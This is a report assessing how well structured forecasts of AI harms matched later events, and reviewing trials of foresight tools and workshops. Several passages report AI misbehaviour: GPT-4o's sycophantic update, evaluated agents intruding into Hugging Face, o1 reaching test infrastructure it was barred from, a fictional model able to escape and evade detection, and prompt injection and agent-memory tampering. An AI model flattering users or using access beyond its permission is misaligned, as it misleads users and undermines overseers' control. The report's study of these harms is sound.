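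The outcomes are often harder to establish than the predictions. Much of what the public knows about the misuse of chatbots comes from OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned. The reports cover only misuse that the company noticed and chose to disclose, so they can show that a harm occurred but not how common it is.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

In February 2017 a workshop in Oxford brought together 36 people, mostly from AI companies, universities and security research organisations. They heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then split into groups to discuss scenarios and possible defences. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) combines notes from the workshop with later research. It covers only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, so the period it covers ended in early 2023. The procedure was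 looser than a Delphi panel, but it counts as structured foresight.

Brundage and colleagues' clearest success was in predicting fraud. They expected AI to write messages tailored to each victim, and thought attackers might no longer need to speak the victim's language. They also expected chatbots to win people's trust in long conversations, and perhaps eventually to pass for another person on a video call. All of this has happened. Scam groups in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria used ChatGPT to translate messages and invent investment personas, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to sound more engaging and less obviously foreign. In early 2024, criminals used a faked video conference to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into paying out about $25 million.

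ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three months before the window closed, but most of the documented cases came later. The scale of the harm is unclear. SiliconANGLE also reports OpenAI's finding that people used its models to detect scams three times more often than to create them. But one scammer's message can go to thousands of people, so these counts don't show whether the models help scammers or their targets more.

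The political predictions came true in a weaker form. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues expected realistic fake videos of leaders and automated influence campaigns. In March 2022, a fake video appeared in which Ukraine's president seemed to tell his soldiers to surrender, but it was crude and fooled few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reports that the company stopped five such operations in three months, and that none seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using its models. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) covers a later campaign that placed anti-American articles in Spanish, and the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026) reports a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI has an interest in describing these efforts as ineffective, and persuasion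 is hard to measure, but the published cases fall well short of the harm to public debate that Brundage and colleagues feared.

Brundage and colleagues' physical scenarios have been the least accurate. In one story, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb slips in among a ministry's own robots and kills the finance minister. No attack of this sort is publicly known. Drones with some autonomous functions have become important in the war in Ukraine, but armies fly them, and Brundage and colleagues were especially worried about small groups and individuals.

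On hacking, "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) cited a survey in which 62 per cent of people at a security conference expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. To its authors' knowledge, no case had yet been publicly documented. One of the first well-documented examples of a largely automated campaign came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model for most of the work of spying on about 30 organisations. Attackers may have used AI in secret much earlier, but judging by the public record, the survey respondents foresaw the right kind of harm and expected it years too early.

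The 2018 report also predicted more generally that attacks using AI would be unusually effective, finely targeted and hard to trace. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), a study of reported cases, found that most abusers used easily accessible features that required little technical skill. The most common tactics involved faking a person's likeness or falsifying evidence. The workshop had therefore correctly identified the material criminals would use, but had expected them to be more skilled.

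The good predictions mostly extended what somebody had already demonstrated. For example, security researchers had built a system that wrote tailored phishing messages on Twitter, and companies were already selling software that imitated voices. As with the Office of Technology Assessment's warnings about databases, the forecasters saw a small version of the harm and asked what would happen if it became cheap. This method is useful, but it is easier than anticipating a harm with no precedent.

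### What OpenAI expected of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the larger versions because it feared they would be used for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. The company released four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest, while it looked for misuse (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

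Their method was closer to threat modelling than to a futures wheel. They sorted possible abusers into three tiers: unskilled people with few resources, people with moderate programming skills who might build, for example, a web spam tool, and well-funded groups such as governments. They monitored online forums where the less skilled tiers tended to organise. They found discussion of misusing GPT-2, which had declined by mid-May, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no direct misuse. They acknowledged that they couldn't see what governments were doing.

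It seems more likely that the fears of February 2019 were a false alarm than that the slow release prevented the harm. A group of students had published a similar model before OpenAI released its largest one, so a determined spammer didn't have to wait for the company. GPT-2 was probably not good enough, since Solaiman and colleagues noted that it still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages consistently.

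Their best prediction, drawn from this, was that the difficulty of using the model gave someone a reason to build a public API, an interface through which other software can request text, and that this would let unskilled people misuse the model on a large scale. They considered this a substantial threat but thought the date hard to predict. OpenAI itself launched such an API seven months later.

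OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* describes how a program called AkiraBot used OpenAI's API to write a different message for each website it targeted. The activity went unnoticed for four months. The kind of harm, the type of abuser and the route all match the prediction in the 2019 analysis. The analysis did not say when this would happen, though OpenAI's own staff were among the people best placed to predict that, at least for the API.

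OpenAI was less successful at anticipating how its models would be used for propaganda. It expected abusers to generate long misleading articles, because people had written such articles by hand in earlier influence operations, so it capped the length of the text its models would produce. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company reports that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules in a pilot study. It had come to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material could be the greater risk.

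Spam also took a form that an analysis of text was unlikely to suggest. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024) examined 120 Facebook pages that posted large numbers of AI-generated pictures. The pictures attracted attention, and some users' comments revealed that they had been fooled, such as those congratulating an AI-generated child on a painting. Scam accounts sometimes replied to these users, asking for personal information or offering products that didn't exist.

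### Two surveys of risk from DeepMind

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) list 21 risks and mark each as "observed" or "anticipated". These labels make the predictions unusually easy to score, because readers can exclude harms that already existed. They compiled the list from research in several fields, campaign groups' reports and news coverage, and added risks from their own experience.

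In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues anticipated four malicious uses of language models that they had not yet observed: cheaper disinformation, fraud, malicious code, and surveillance or censorship. All four have since occurred. For example, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that some accounts had used ChatGPT while working on a tool to monitor social media for criticism of China. Weidinger and colleagues also explained how language models could aid fraud. They noted that most scams began with an automated message and switched to a human when the victim answered, and they expected language models to keep the automated part going for longer.

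They also anticipated two harms from conversing with chatbots. One was that people would trust human-like chatbots too much, which has happened. The other was that chatbots would exploit users' trust, for instance by steering them into revealing private information. People do tell chatbots a great deal, but there is little public evidence of chatbots deliberately eliciting private information, so it is unclear whether this second harm has occurred.

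This is a good record, though the entries are broad and few include a date or a size. It is also weak evidence that the exercise discovered anything, because most of the risks came from earlier work. *The AI risk repository* (2024) then used the 2021 taxonomy as the starting point for its own categories, partly because researchers cited it so often. The 24 risks that Saeri's panel rated in 2025 came from that repository. Agreement among lists of AI risks may therefore reflect a common source more than independent judgement.

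*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a longer study published by DeepMind in April 2024 and written by Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and colleagues, warned that companies might exploit users' emotional dependence, or let people come to depend on an assistant without committing to meet their needs. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Some users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days. The study's warning was specific and came 16 months earlier, but it had a precedent, because users of the companion app Replika had grieved publicly in February 2023 when its maker changed how their companions behaved. It is not yet clear whether some of the study's other concerns will prove correct, such as those about millions of assistants bargaining and competing on behalf of different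 people.

The table scores the main predictions. Hindsight affects these verdicts, and a stricter scorer would mark several as partial.

| Prediction | Kind | Date | Scale | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored fraud in any language (2018) | Right | Tools on time, most known cases later | Unclear | Right |
| Fake videos of leaders (2018) | Right | On time | Small effect so far | Right |
| Bombing by a commercial robot (2018) | No known case | – | – | – |
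| AI-written propaganda (2018, 2019, 2021) | Right | Too early for GPT-2 | Smaller audiences than feared | Too much attention to long articles |
| Web spam through an API (2019) | Right | None given | None given | Right |
| Too much trust in human-like chatbots (2021) | Right | None given | None given | Partly right |
| Dependence on an assistant that its maker changes (2024) | Right, but with a precedent | None given | None given | Right |

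### Working back from the harms

The comparison below starts from harms that happened and looks for the earliest structured warning of each. Starting from predictions leaves out harms that nobody listed, which can make forecasters look better than they were. The search may have missed obscure documents, so where a warning was found, the lead time given is a minimum.

After OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, it prepared mainly for people to generate misleading political content and to write malicious software with its coding model. By March 2022, it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including writing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI wrote that it either hadn't anticipated these uses or hadn't expected them to be so common.

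The second explanation seems closer to the truth, because the company's own 2019 analysis had named the general problems. Solaiman and colleagues had discussed spam and described how internet users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting offensive messages. They concluded that future products would need designs that allowed for malicious users. But the company ranked the risks wrongly. Influence operations were more alarming and had attracted more research, so they shaped its first rules and detection systems. OpenAI adds that existing academic tests often didn't reflect the misuse it saw in practice, so more testing of the usual sort might not have corrected the ranking.

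*Sexual deepfakes.* In late 2017, while Brundage and colleagues were writing, Reddit users began sharing pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with other people's. They added a paragraph about these videos. Their scenarios already included fabricated video, but the victims were heads of state.

The report missed this harm even though it fell within the report's scope. The harm was malicious, threatened the security of individuals and needed only technology that existed at the time. Faked nude photographs of celebrities had also circulated for years. Workshop participants who work with victims of sexual abuse or harassment might well have thought of it. Hobbyists built the early tools, so no company was running tests that could have caught the problem.

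AI-generated sexual images of real people appeared without warning in 2017, but the harm was then easy to foresee for every later image generator. When OpenAI previewed its image model DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it had removed explicit pictures from the training data and restricted the use of real faces. Other developers took fewer precautions. In January 2026, about eight years after the harm emerged, xAI restricted its chatbot Grok because users had made it undress women and children in photographs on a large scale.

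Emotional dependence on chatbots has the longest history of informal warnings. In 1976, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described how people had confided in ELIZA, his very simple chatbot from the 1960s. The 2021 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues is one of the earliest structured warnings about modern language models. It illustrates the risk with an invented exchange in which an anxious, sad user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the chatbot falsely claims to be a qualified therapist. It also mentions addictive products and the possibility that conversation would leave users worse off.

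The taxonomy was only partly right about how the harm would happen. It focused on users who overestimate what a chatbot can do, but many people who became attached to Replika knew it was software and were still hurt when it changed. The public distress over Replika came 14 months after the taxonomy was published. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had confided in a chatbot for weeks, and American families later sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of teenagers.

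In its August 2024 safety report for GPT-4o, OpenAI noted that some early testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model, and it called for further study. It did not announce until October 2025, nearly four years after the taxonomy, that it would add emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

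The warnings came from reasoning about training and from experiments on models. In September 2021 Ajeya Cotra argued that a model trained to earn human approval might become a "sycophant" that does whatever wins approval in the short term. In December 2022 researchers led by Ethan Perez at Anthropic published tests in which larger models tended to repeat a user's stated opinions. The 2021 taxonomy covers only a narrow version of the idea, in which a chatbot agrees with a user who introduces a harmful stereotype. Testing gave a clear warning 28 months ahead, though foresight might have helped anticipate what such flattery would do to someone in a crisis.

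The best-known case of AI agents entering outside systems is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. According to *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), an opinion piece by a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the agents took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI didn't realise for several days that its own agents were responsible. The intrusion caused no consequential harm.

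People had imagined this kind of event in some detail, although the article blames a failure of imagination. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 months before the Hugging Face intrusion, an outside group tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, and found that it could not do so effectively. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that another of its models, o1, had reached a part of the test infrastructure that it wasn't supposed to use, which was a near miss much like the intrusion. The route was less expected, because discussion had concentrated on a model that escapes to survive or gain power, whereas these agents did their damage during a test of their abilities.

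| Harm | Earliest structured warning | Developer's tests at the time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spam and racist role play, 2020–22 | OpenAI's analysis of GPT-2, November 2019, in general terms | Aimed mainly at political content and malicious code | 7 to 28 months |
| Sexual deepfakes, late 2017 | None found | None, as hobbyists made the tools | None at first, about eight years for Grok |
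| Emotional dependence, public by February 2023 | DeepMind's taxonomy, December 2021 | Signs in OpenAI's tests in 2024, routine tests announced in October 2025 | 14 months |
| Sycophancy, April 2025 | Tests by Anthropic researchers, December 2022 | No release test for it, though some testers had doubts | 28 months |
| Agents in outside systems, July 2026 | Threat model behind the tests of GPT-4, March 2023 | The harm occurred during a test | 40 months |

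Four of the five harms had a structured warning of some kind, which is stronger evidence against Collingridge's premise about early ignorance than the older record provides. But five well-known cases are a very small sample, and they leave out harms too gradual for anyone to have noticed yet. The warning about dependence came from a survey of existing research, the one about sycophancy from experiments, and those about spam and agents from threat modelling. None came from a futures wheel, a scenario matrix or a tabletop exercise, but this may only mean that AI companies seldom used those methods or seldom published the results.

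Several gaps in these forecasts come from deliberate exclusions. Brundage and colleagues excluded unintended harms and second- and third-order effects such as mass unemployment. Weidinger and colleagues excluded models that combine language with images, risks that depend on a specific application, and risks that would require capabilities several years away. Each exclusion was reasonable, because no study can cover everything. But a reader who relied on both reports would have found almost nothing about autonomous agents causing damage by accident. A developer could reduce this problem with little effort by listing what each assessment excludes and making someone responsible for each item.

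### Right about the danger, wrong about the date

Experts can understand how a harm would happen and still be badly wrong about when. The clearest example is *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study published in July 2025, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 forecasters with strong records, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

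The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent when the experts were asked to suppose that an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most of them didn't expect a model to do this before 2030. The institute and the test's creators checked, and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already matched such a team.

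Because the experts got the date wrong, a government that relied on both their risk estimates and their date would have underestimated the five-year risk by a factor of almost five. An annual risk of 0.3 per cent adds up to about 1.5 per cent over five years, while one of 1.5 per cent adds up to about 7.3 per cent. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders could bring the annual risk back down to 0.4 per cent, so the error would mainly have led the government to adopt these measures too late.

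Nobody knows whether the 1.5 per cent estimate was right. No such epidemic has followed, but even if the estimate was exactly correct, the chance of avoiding one between April 2025 and December 2026 was more than 97 per cent. The study's great advantage is that the experts tied the higher risk to a test result rather than a year, so their estimate became usable as soon as a model passed the test.

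Forecast dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human work, a gap of 69 years between events that sound similar. Both dates had moved earlier since the previous year's survey, the first by 13 years and the second by 48. The report also notes that few forecasts in the field have known outcomes, so there is little basis for judging which forecasters to trust.

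The panel that Saeri and colleagues organised made forecasts that can eventually be checked. It gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, the highest figure for any of its five most severe risks. If that risk is spread evenly, there was about a 95 per cent chance of no such catastrophe in the first year, so the absence of one in 2026 is almost no evidence against the forecast. The forecast may also be hard to score in 2030, because Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could belong both under dangerous capabilities and under weapons and cyberattacks. They describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

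### Scenarios and games as forecasts

Most scenario writers refuse to be judged on accuracy. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to score than most scenarios because it tells its story month by month. In the story, AI agents take over more and more of the work of AI research, China steals a leading American model in February 2027, and a misaligned system gains enormous influence later that year. As of December 2026, the most serious harms in the story are not yet due, so it would be wrong to count them as either hits or false alarms.

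The earlier part of the story concerns capabilities more than harms. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of its descriptions of events were on track. One passage can be compared with the Hugging Face incident. In January 2027, the fictional company's safety team finds that its newest model could probably hack into other servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it escaped. Real agents entered another company's systems six months before then. But the passage describes an ability to survive independently, and the intrusion isn't evidence of that, so the passage is at most a partial match for the type of incident.

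Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, published an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It is a year-by-year story, and the period it covers is nearly over. He anticipated the popularity of chatbots, models that reason in steps, training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on exports of AI chips. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories by about now. Political division online is real, but much of it has older causes, and the published cases of AI propaganda are far too small to explain it. He therefore predicted the technology better than its effects, as American forecasters had in the period that Wise studied. His success is also weak evidence for scenario writing, since many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers remember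 the one who did well.

Games produce a different kind of evidence. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, players act as governments and AI companies and decide what to build, share or conceal. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. Facilitators repeatedly saw players race each other, and good outcomes usually required rivals to cooperate. Real AI companies have also competed intensely, but this is only weak evidence that the game can predict such behavior, because it makes its players rivals and its rules set what they gain by going first.

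For the same reason, results from such games don't give probabilities. If 20 of 43 games ended in catastrophe, that would show that catastrophe is a common result under those rules with those players, not that the chance of catastrophe is 47 per cent. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, so its plot also partly reflects how people behaved in games. A developer can learn from a game that its own managers tend to keep quiet about a dangerous result when a competitor is close behind. That is worth knowing before it happens, even if nobody has predicted the date.

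## What foresight methods have added in trials on AI systems

Few AI companies have published foresight exercises, so the record of past warnings can't show what a futures wheel or a scenario workshop would have found. Researchers have started to run such exercises on products including chatbots, a talking toy and hospital software. Their trials show fairly clearly which harms people and language models list. It is much harder to tell whether the lists are right, because nearly all the trials rely on ratings instead of checking the lists against later events.

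### Software that suggests harms

The early tools were mostly for a developer working alone. With AHA!, which Zana Buçinca and colleagues introduced in 2023, the user describes a planned AI system, and the software sets up short stories in which the system fails a particular person in a particular way. Crowd workers or a language model then describe the harm that follows. Using both produced a wider variety of examples of harm than using either alone.

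BLIP collects online articles about the unwelcome effects of digital technologies, then summarises and sorts them. In small studies with 15 computer scientists, participants listed more effects, and a wider variety of them, with BLIP than from memory or after an ordinary web search. Few trials compare a method with unaided judgement, as these did, but participants were helped by reading about past failures rather than by following a procedure for imagining new ones.

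*Farsight* (2024) combined the two ideas. As a developer writes a prompt, the tool shows news reports of similar incidents, and a language model suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. In a trial, 42 people identified 895 distinct harms for AI features such as an email summariser, and became better at thinking of harms without the tool. Three raters scored each harm. They rated the likelihood that a rewritten email would leak data from other people's email at 3, 1 and 2 out of 4. If raters differ this much over an ordinary software fault, their average rating is a poor guide to how often it would happen.

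*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that matches a new product with relevant past incidents, using records of 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. A language model rated the system's recommendations above those of a generic baseline in 86 per cent of comparisons, and in 85 per cent for products from a later period. People checked a sample of the final judgements, but a language model had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the system. The ratings don't show whether the later products went on to have similar incidents.

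### Simulated agents and people draw the same wheel

In the most detailed trial, *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) chose four products at different stages of development: a companion chatbot that is already widely used; a soft toy that answers children's science questions; a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative; and a concept for an app that would match people seeking to end their lives with providers. The last two test the method at the stage when, according to Collingridge, people know too little to act.

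For each product, six simulated participants drew a futures wheel. Each participant was a copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with a one-word attitude to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". They worked separately through three rings of consequences, then sorted their own third-ring consequences into risks and benefits. Another model merged the lists and removed duplicates. In a pilot without the attitudes, more than 90 per cent of the third-ring consequences were risks.

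Fröhling and colleagues repeated this 30 times per product. The average number of consequences per run ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot. Of these, 32 to 58 were risks, or 27 to 47 after removing duplicates. After about 20 runs, few new ideas appeared.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople drew wheels in an online version of the same task, each working alone. Of these 84 people, 36 could ask an AI for suggestions. A panel of 170 other experts then rated risks from the agents, and a separate panel of 120 rated risks from the people. The raters didn't know who or what had produced each risk.

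The main question was whether a risk was "systemic". The definition, adapted from European Union rules, covers significant effects that can spread widely, whether on international markets, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It would include a general decline in young people's social skills but not one teenager's loneliness.

The raters judged 103 of the 110 risks listed by the agents to be systemic. Experts without AI help listed 7 to 17 risks per product. The raters judged two of their 17 risks for the griefbot to be systemic, but all seven for the assisted-dying app. People with AI help listed 13 to 33 risks per product, about as many as the agents, but only 24 to 63 per cent were systemic.

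The lists also differed in tone and subject. The agents wrote in an administrative style about problems such as compliance costs and courts overloaded by lawsuits over avatars. Laypeople wrote about things that could happen to them or someone they knew, such as losing a job or someone using the app against an unwilling person. Raters found the human risks more likely and more severe, but less novel. Fröhling and colleagues classed none of the human risks as political or economic, and the agents produced nothing about the environment.

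Seven senior specialists also reviewed the lists in interviews. They accepted about three-quarters of the agent risks as systemic and rejected others for several reasons. Data breaches, they said, could happen with any AI product, and "changes in family values" could mean almost anything. One specialist doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion. The specialists then added 19 risks of their own. For example, a child might tell the toy about abuse and nobody else would hear of it, griefbots might take over funeral arrangements from families and religious communities, and the assisted-dying app could create a grey market in drugs.

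So the agents were good at producing a first list of risks. Several specialists said that this let them spend their time on filtering and adding context, and one had never thought about some of the risks in that way. But the trial doesn't show that the futures wheel helped, because the agents and the people all used it. The difference in systemic risks is also less impressive than it looks, because the agents' last prompt asked for systemic consequences in much the same terms that the raters later used. The agents' score is therefore partly a measure of how well they followed instructions.

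A more basic limit is that the ratings measure how plausible experts find a harm, not whether it occurs. An expert who has read a lot about over-reliance on chatbots will probably find another warning about it plausible, whether or not the harm becomes common. The lists for the griefbot and the assisted-dying app are more useful as forecasts, because those products are new or don't exist yet. The lists are public and dated, so researchers could score them in a few years, though an entry such as "ethical decay spreads widely through societies" would be very hard to score.

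Fröhling and colleagues studied particular uses of AI, which leaves another gap for frontier developers. They acknowledge that a highly capable model may create risks regardless of how people use it. Stronger models would probably write better lists than GPT-4.1 mini did, but they would have to be asked a different question to cover such risks.

### Does structure help a team?

Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with 54 people. Six teams assessed Salieri, the companion chatbot used as an example earlier, and four assessed a system for allocating donated kidneys. Half the teams could use an AI assistant that gave hints, grouped ideas and found related incidents.

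For the chatbot, teams with the assistant listed 48 per cent more benefits, risks and mitigations. Raters also found their risks more plausible, scoring them 3.86 out of 5 compared with 3.56. For the kidney system, teams with the assistant listed 22 per cent more items, but the quality improved little. The chatbot comparison had three teams on each side, so one unusually good team could account for much of the difference.

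The assistant mainly helped people who were stuck. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from it, and participants mostly wanted to think of their own first. One participant noticed that the team became less critical of the assistant's suggestions under time pressure.

The study also included free-form brainstorming as a control, so it is one of the few trials that offer any evidence on whether structure helps. Besides the futures wheel, some teams used empathy mapping, in which they imagine what a particular user sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. Govers and colleagues report a clear advantage for structured methods. Their ratings of chatbot risks support this claim for empathy mapping, but much less for the wheel.

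| Method | Plausibility (1–5) | Probability (1–7) | Severity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form brainstorming | 3.72 | 4.63 | 3.34 |
| Empathy mapping | 4.03 | 4.98 | 3.61 |
| Futures wheel, first ring | 3.69 | 4.51 | 3.40 |
| Futures wheel, second ring | 3.55 | 4.48 | 3.44 |
| Futures wheel, third ring | 3.32 | 4.34 | 3.46 |

Teams that used the wheel did list more risks than free-form teams, and raters considered those risks slightly more severe. So a developer who wants to hear about unlikely but serious harms might still prefer the wheel. But the differences are small, only a few teams used each method, and nobody knows which of the risks will turn out to be real.

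Govers and colleagues also noticed that the risks people identified were more systemic and longer-term than the AI's, the opposite of what Fröhling and colleagues found. Differences in the prompts probably explain much of this disagreement. Govers and colleagues told their assistant to give one specific, actionable risk in under ten words, while the agents in the other study had to trace consequences through three rings, out to society as a whole. Developers who use a language model for foresight should expect it to suggest the kinds of harm they ask about, so they should vary their prompts.

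Chatbot teams with the assistant finished less anxious, more confident in their ability to assess risks and more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend. Premortems, by contrast, tend to lower confidence in a plan. This side effect calls for some caution, because the study can't show whether the teams had found good remedies or were falsely reassured.

### Checks against recorded incidents

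Computing researchers mostly use scenarios for purposes other than anticipating harms. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers published over ten years, 21 of them mainly about AI. The most common purpose, in 22 papers, was to learn what users and other affected people need or value. Only ten used scenarios mainly to anticipate threats, and four of those, all from 2024, concerned AI. Two of the 59 used scenarios written by language models.

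*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison with real harms. It collects risks from model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It compares these with 967 risks from research papers and reports, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which is based largely on news reports.

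| Type of harm | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4 per cent | 17 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Misinformation | 10 per cent | 6 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Privacy and security | 3 per cent | 12 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2 per cent | 18 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6 per cent | 7 per cent | 2 per cent |

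Developers wrote mainly about bias and technical failures, which together made up about half of the incidents. They wrote little about malicious use, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15 per cent of incidents. A workshop that included a fraud investigator might well correct this gap.

These shares don't show how many of the harms researchers anticipated, however. A list with 17 per cent of its entries on malicious use could include every kind of misuse that occurred, or none. The 4 per cent figure for social and economic harm also doesn't show that researchers worry about it too much, because slow harms rarely produce a single event for a newspaper to report. Many of the risks and incidents date from the same years, so the comparison doesn't test forecasting, and most of the risks didn't come from a foresight exercise.

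Incident counts can mislead in other ways. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a ranked list of the main security risks in applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared a ranking based on a vote by about 29 practitioners with one based on 6,639 labelled incidents. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the margin of error included zero.

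The practitioners ranked prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that the model reads, as the top risk, but it ranked twelfth in the incident record. Lambros and Wilson suggest that developers defend against it actively, so fewer attacks succeed. If so, the count is low partly because the warning worked. Practitioners ranked tampering with an AI agent's long-term memory fourth, but it ranked sixteenth by incidents, probably because the threat is so new. A company that relied only on the incident record would neglect both risks.

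A better check would match individual predictions with later incidents, and researchers have already labelled some incidents that it could use. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies the same labels to the AI risks that companies disclose and to 1,901 incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) sorts 1,331 incidents involving children by type of harm and by what went wrong. Researchers could compare the toy risks listed in Fröhling and colleagues' study with incidents involving children that happened after the list was complete.

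None of these studies compares a foresight list with a red team's findings on the same system. That comparison would show most directly whether foresight adds anything to testing. A company could run it cheaply by giving a workshop and a red team the same product and the same number of staff hours. Outsiders could then count what each group found that the other missed. The company would have to follow the product for a year or two to learn which findings mattered.

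### Turning a finding into a test, a threat model or an indicator

Identifying a risk protects nobody until someone can check for it. Rao and colleagues argue that a risk statement should at least specify the situation and context in which the harm might occur. One model card for a video generator included the warning that it "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to harms as different as romance fraud and a fake political speech.

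The story of a child who tells the AI toy about abuse is a good candidate for conversion. The developer first makes the story specific. A seven-year-old, alone with the toy at bedtime, says that an uncle hurts her and asks the toy to keep it secret. The toy promises to, and no adult who could help finds out.

To test the toy, child-protection specialists write 100 disclosures, some direct and some vague, and 100 harmless remarks that sound similar, such as a complaint about a pillow fight. Actors record them in children's voices, because the toy may mishear young children. The toy passes if it doesn't promise secrecy, encourages the child to tell a trusted adult and flags the conversation. Suppose it flags 80 of the disclosures and two of the harmless remarks.

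Even with these good results, most of the toy's flags would be wrong in real use. If children have a million conversations with the toy each month and 50 include a disclosure, the toy will correctly flag about 40. It will also flag about 20,000 harmless conversations, or 500 for every disclosure it catches. No company could call the police about all of them. But a kind and careful reply does little damage when the flag is wrong, so the toy could give one every time it flags a conversation and send only the clearest cases to a trained reviewer.

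In the threat model, the loss is that abuse continues after a child has asked for help. The analyst follows a flagged conversation through the product and finds that the toy sends alerts to the parents' phones. If a parent is the abuser, the alert shows that parent what the child said. The toy could therefore put the child in greater danger even if it passed every conversation test. The developer can prevent this by keeping such conversations out of the parents' app and sending them to the reviewer instead.

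After release, the developer tracks the share of flagged conversations selected for review that a reviewer reads within 24 hours, having decided in advance to suspend sales if it falls below, say, 95 per cent. Counting flags alone would be misleading, because a month with none could mean that no child disclosed abuse or that the detector had failed. Staff can check that the detector works by playing recorded disclosures to a few ordinary toys every week.

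Public incident records are a poor substitute for this kind of monitoring. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in an OECD monitor, but warns that people systematically underreport harm from AI. A disclosure that no adult heard about would not appear in either source.

### Which harms can be converted

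What a developer can do with a finding depends mostly on where the harm shows up.

| Where the harm shows up | Example | What the developer can make of it |
|---|---|---|
| In a single reply or action | The toy promises to keep abuse secret | A test to repeat before each release |
| In a series of steps by someone with a motive | A fraudster uses a griefbot to ask a widow for money | A threat model with places to intervene |
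| Gradually, in the people who use the product | Children spend less time playing with each other | An indicator, with a baseline and a comparison group |
| In another organisation's decisions | A health department cuts counselling because its chatbot is popular | A contract term, or an indicator that the other organisation reports |
| Across society, with many possible causes | Trust between people declines | Usually nothing that one developer can measure |

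Developers can make many gradual harms measurable, but only if they collect baseline data before release. For the toy, that means measuring how much children play together before they own one.

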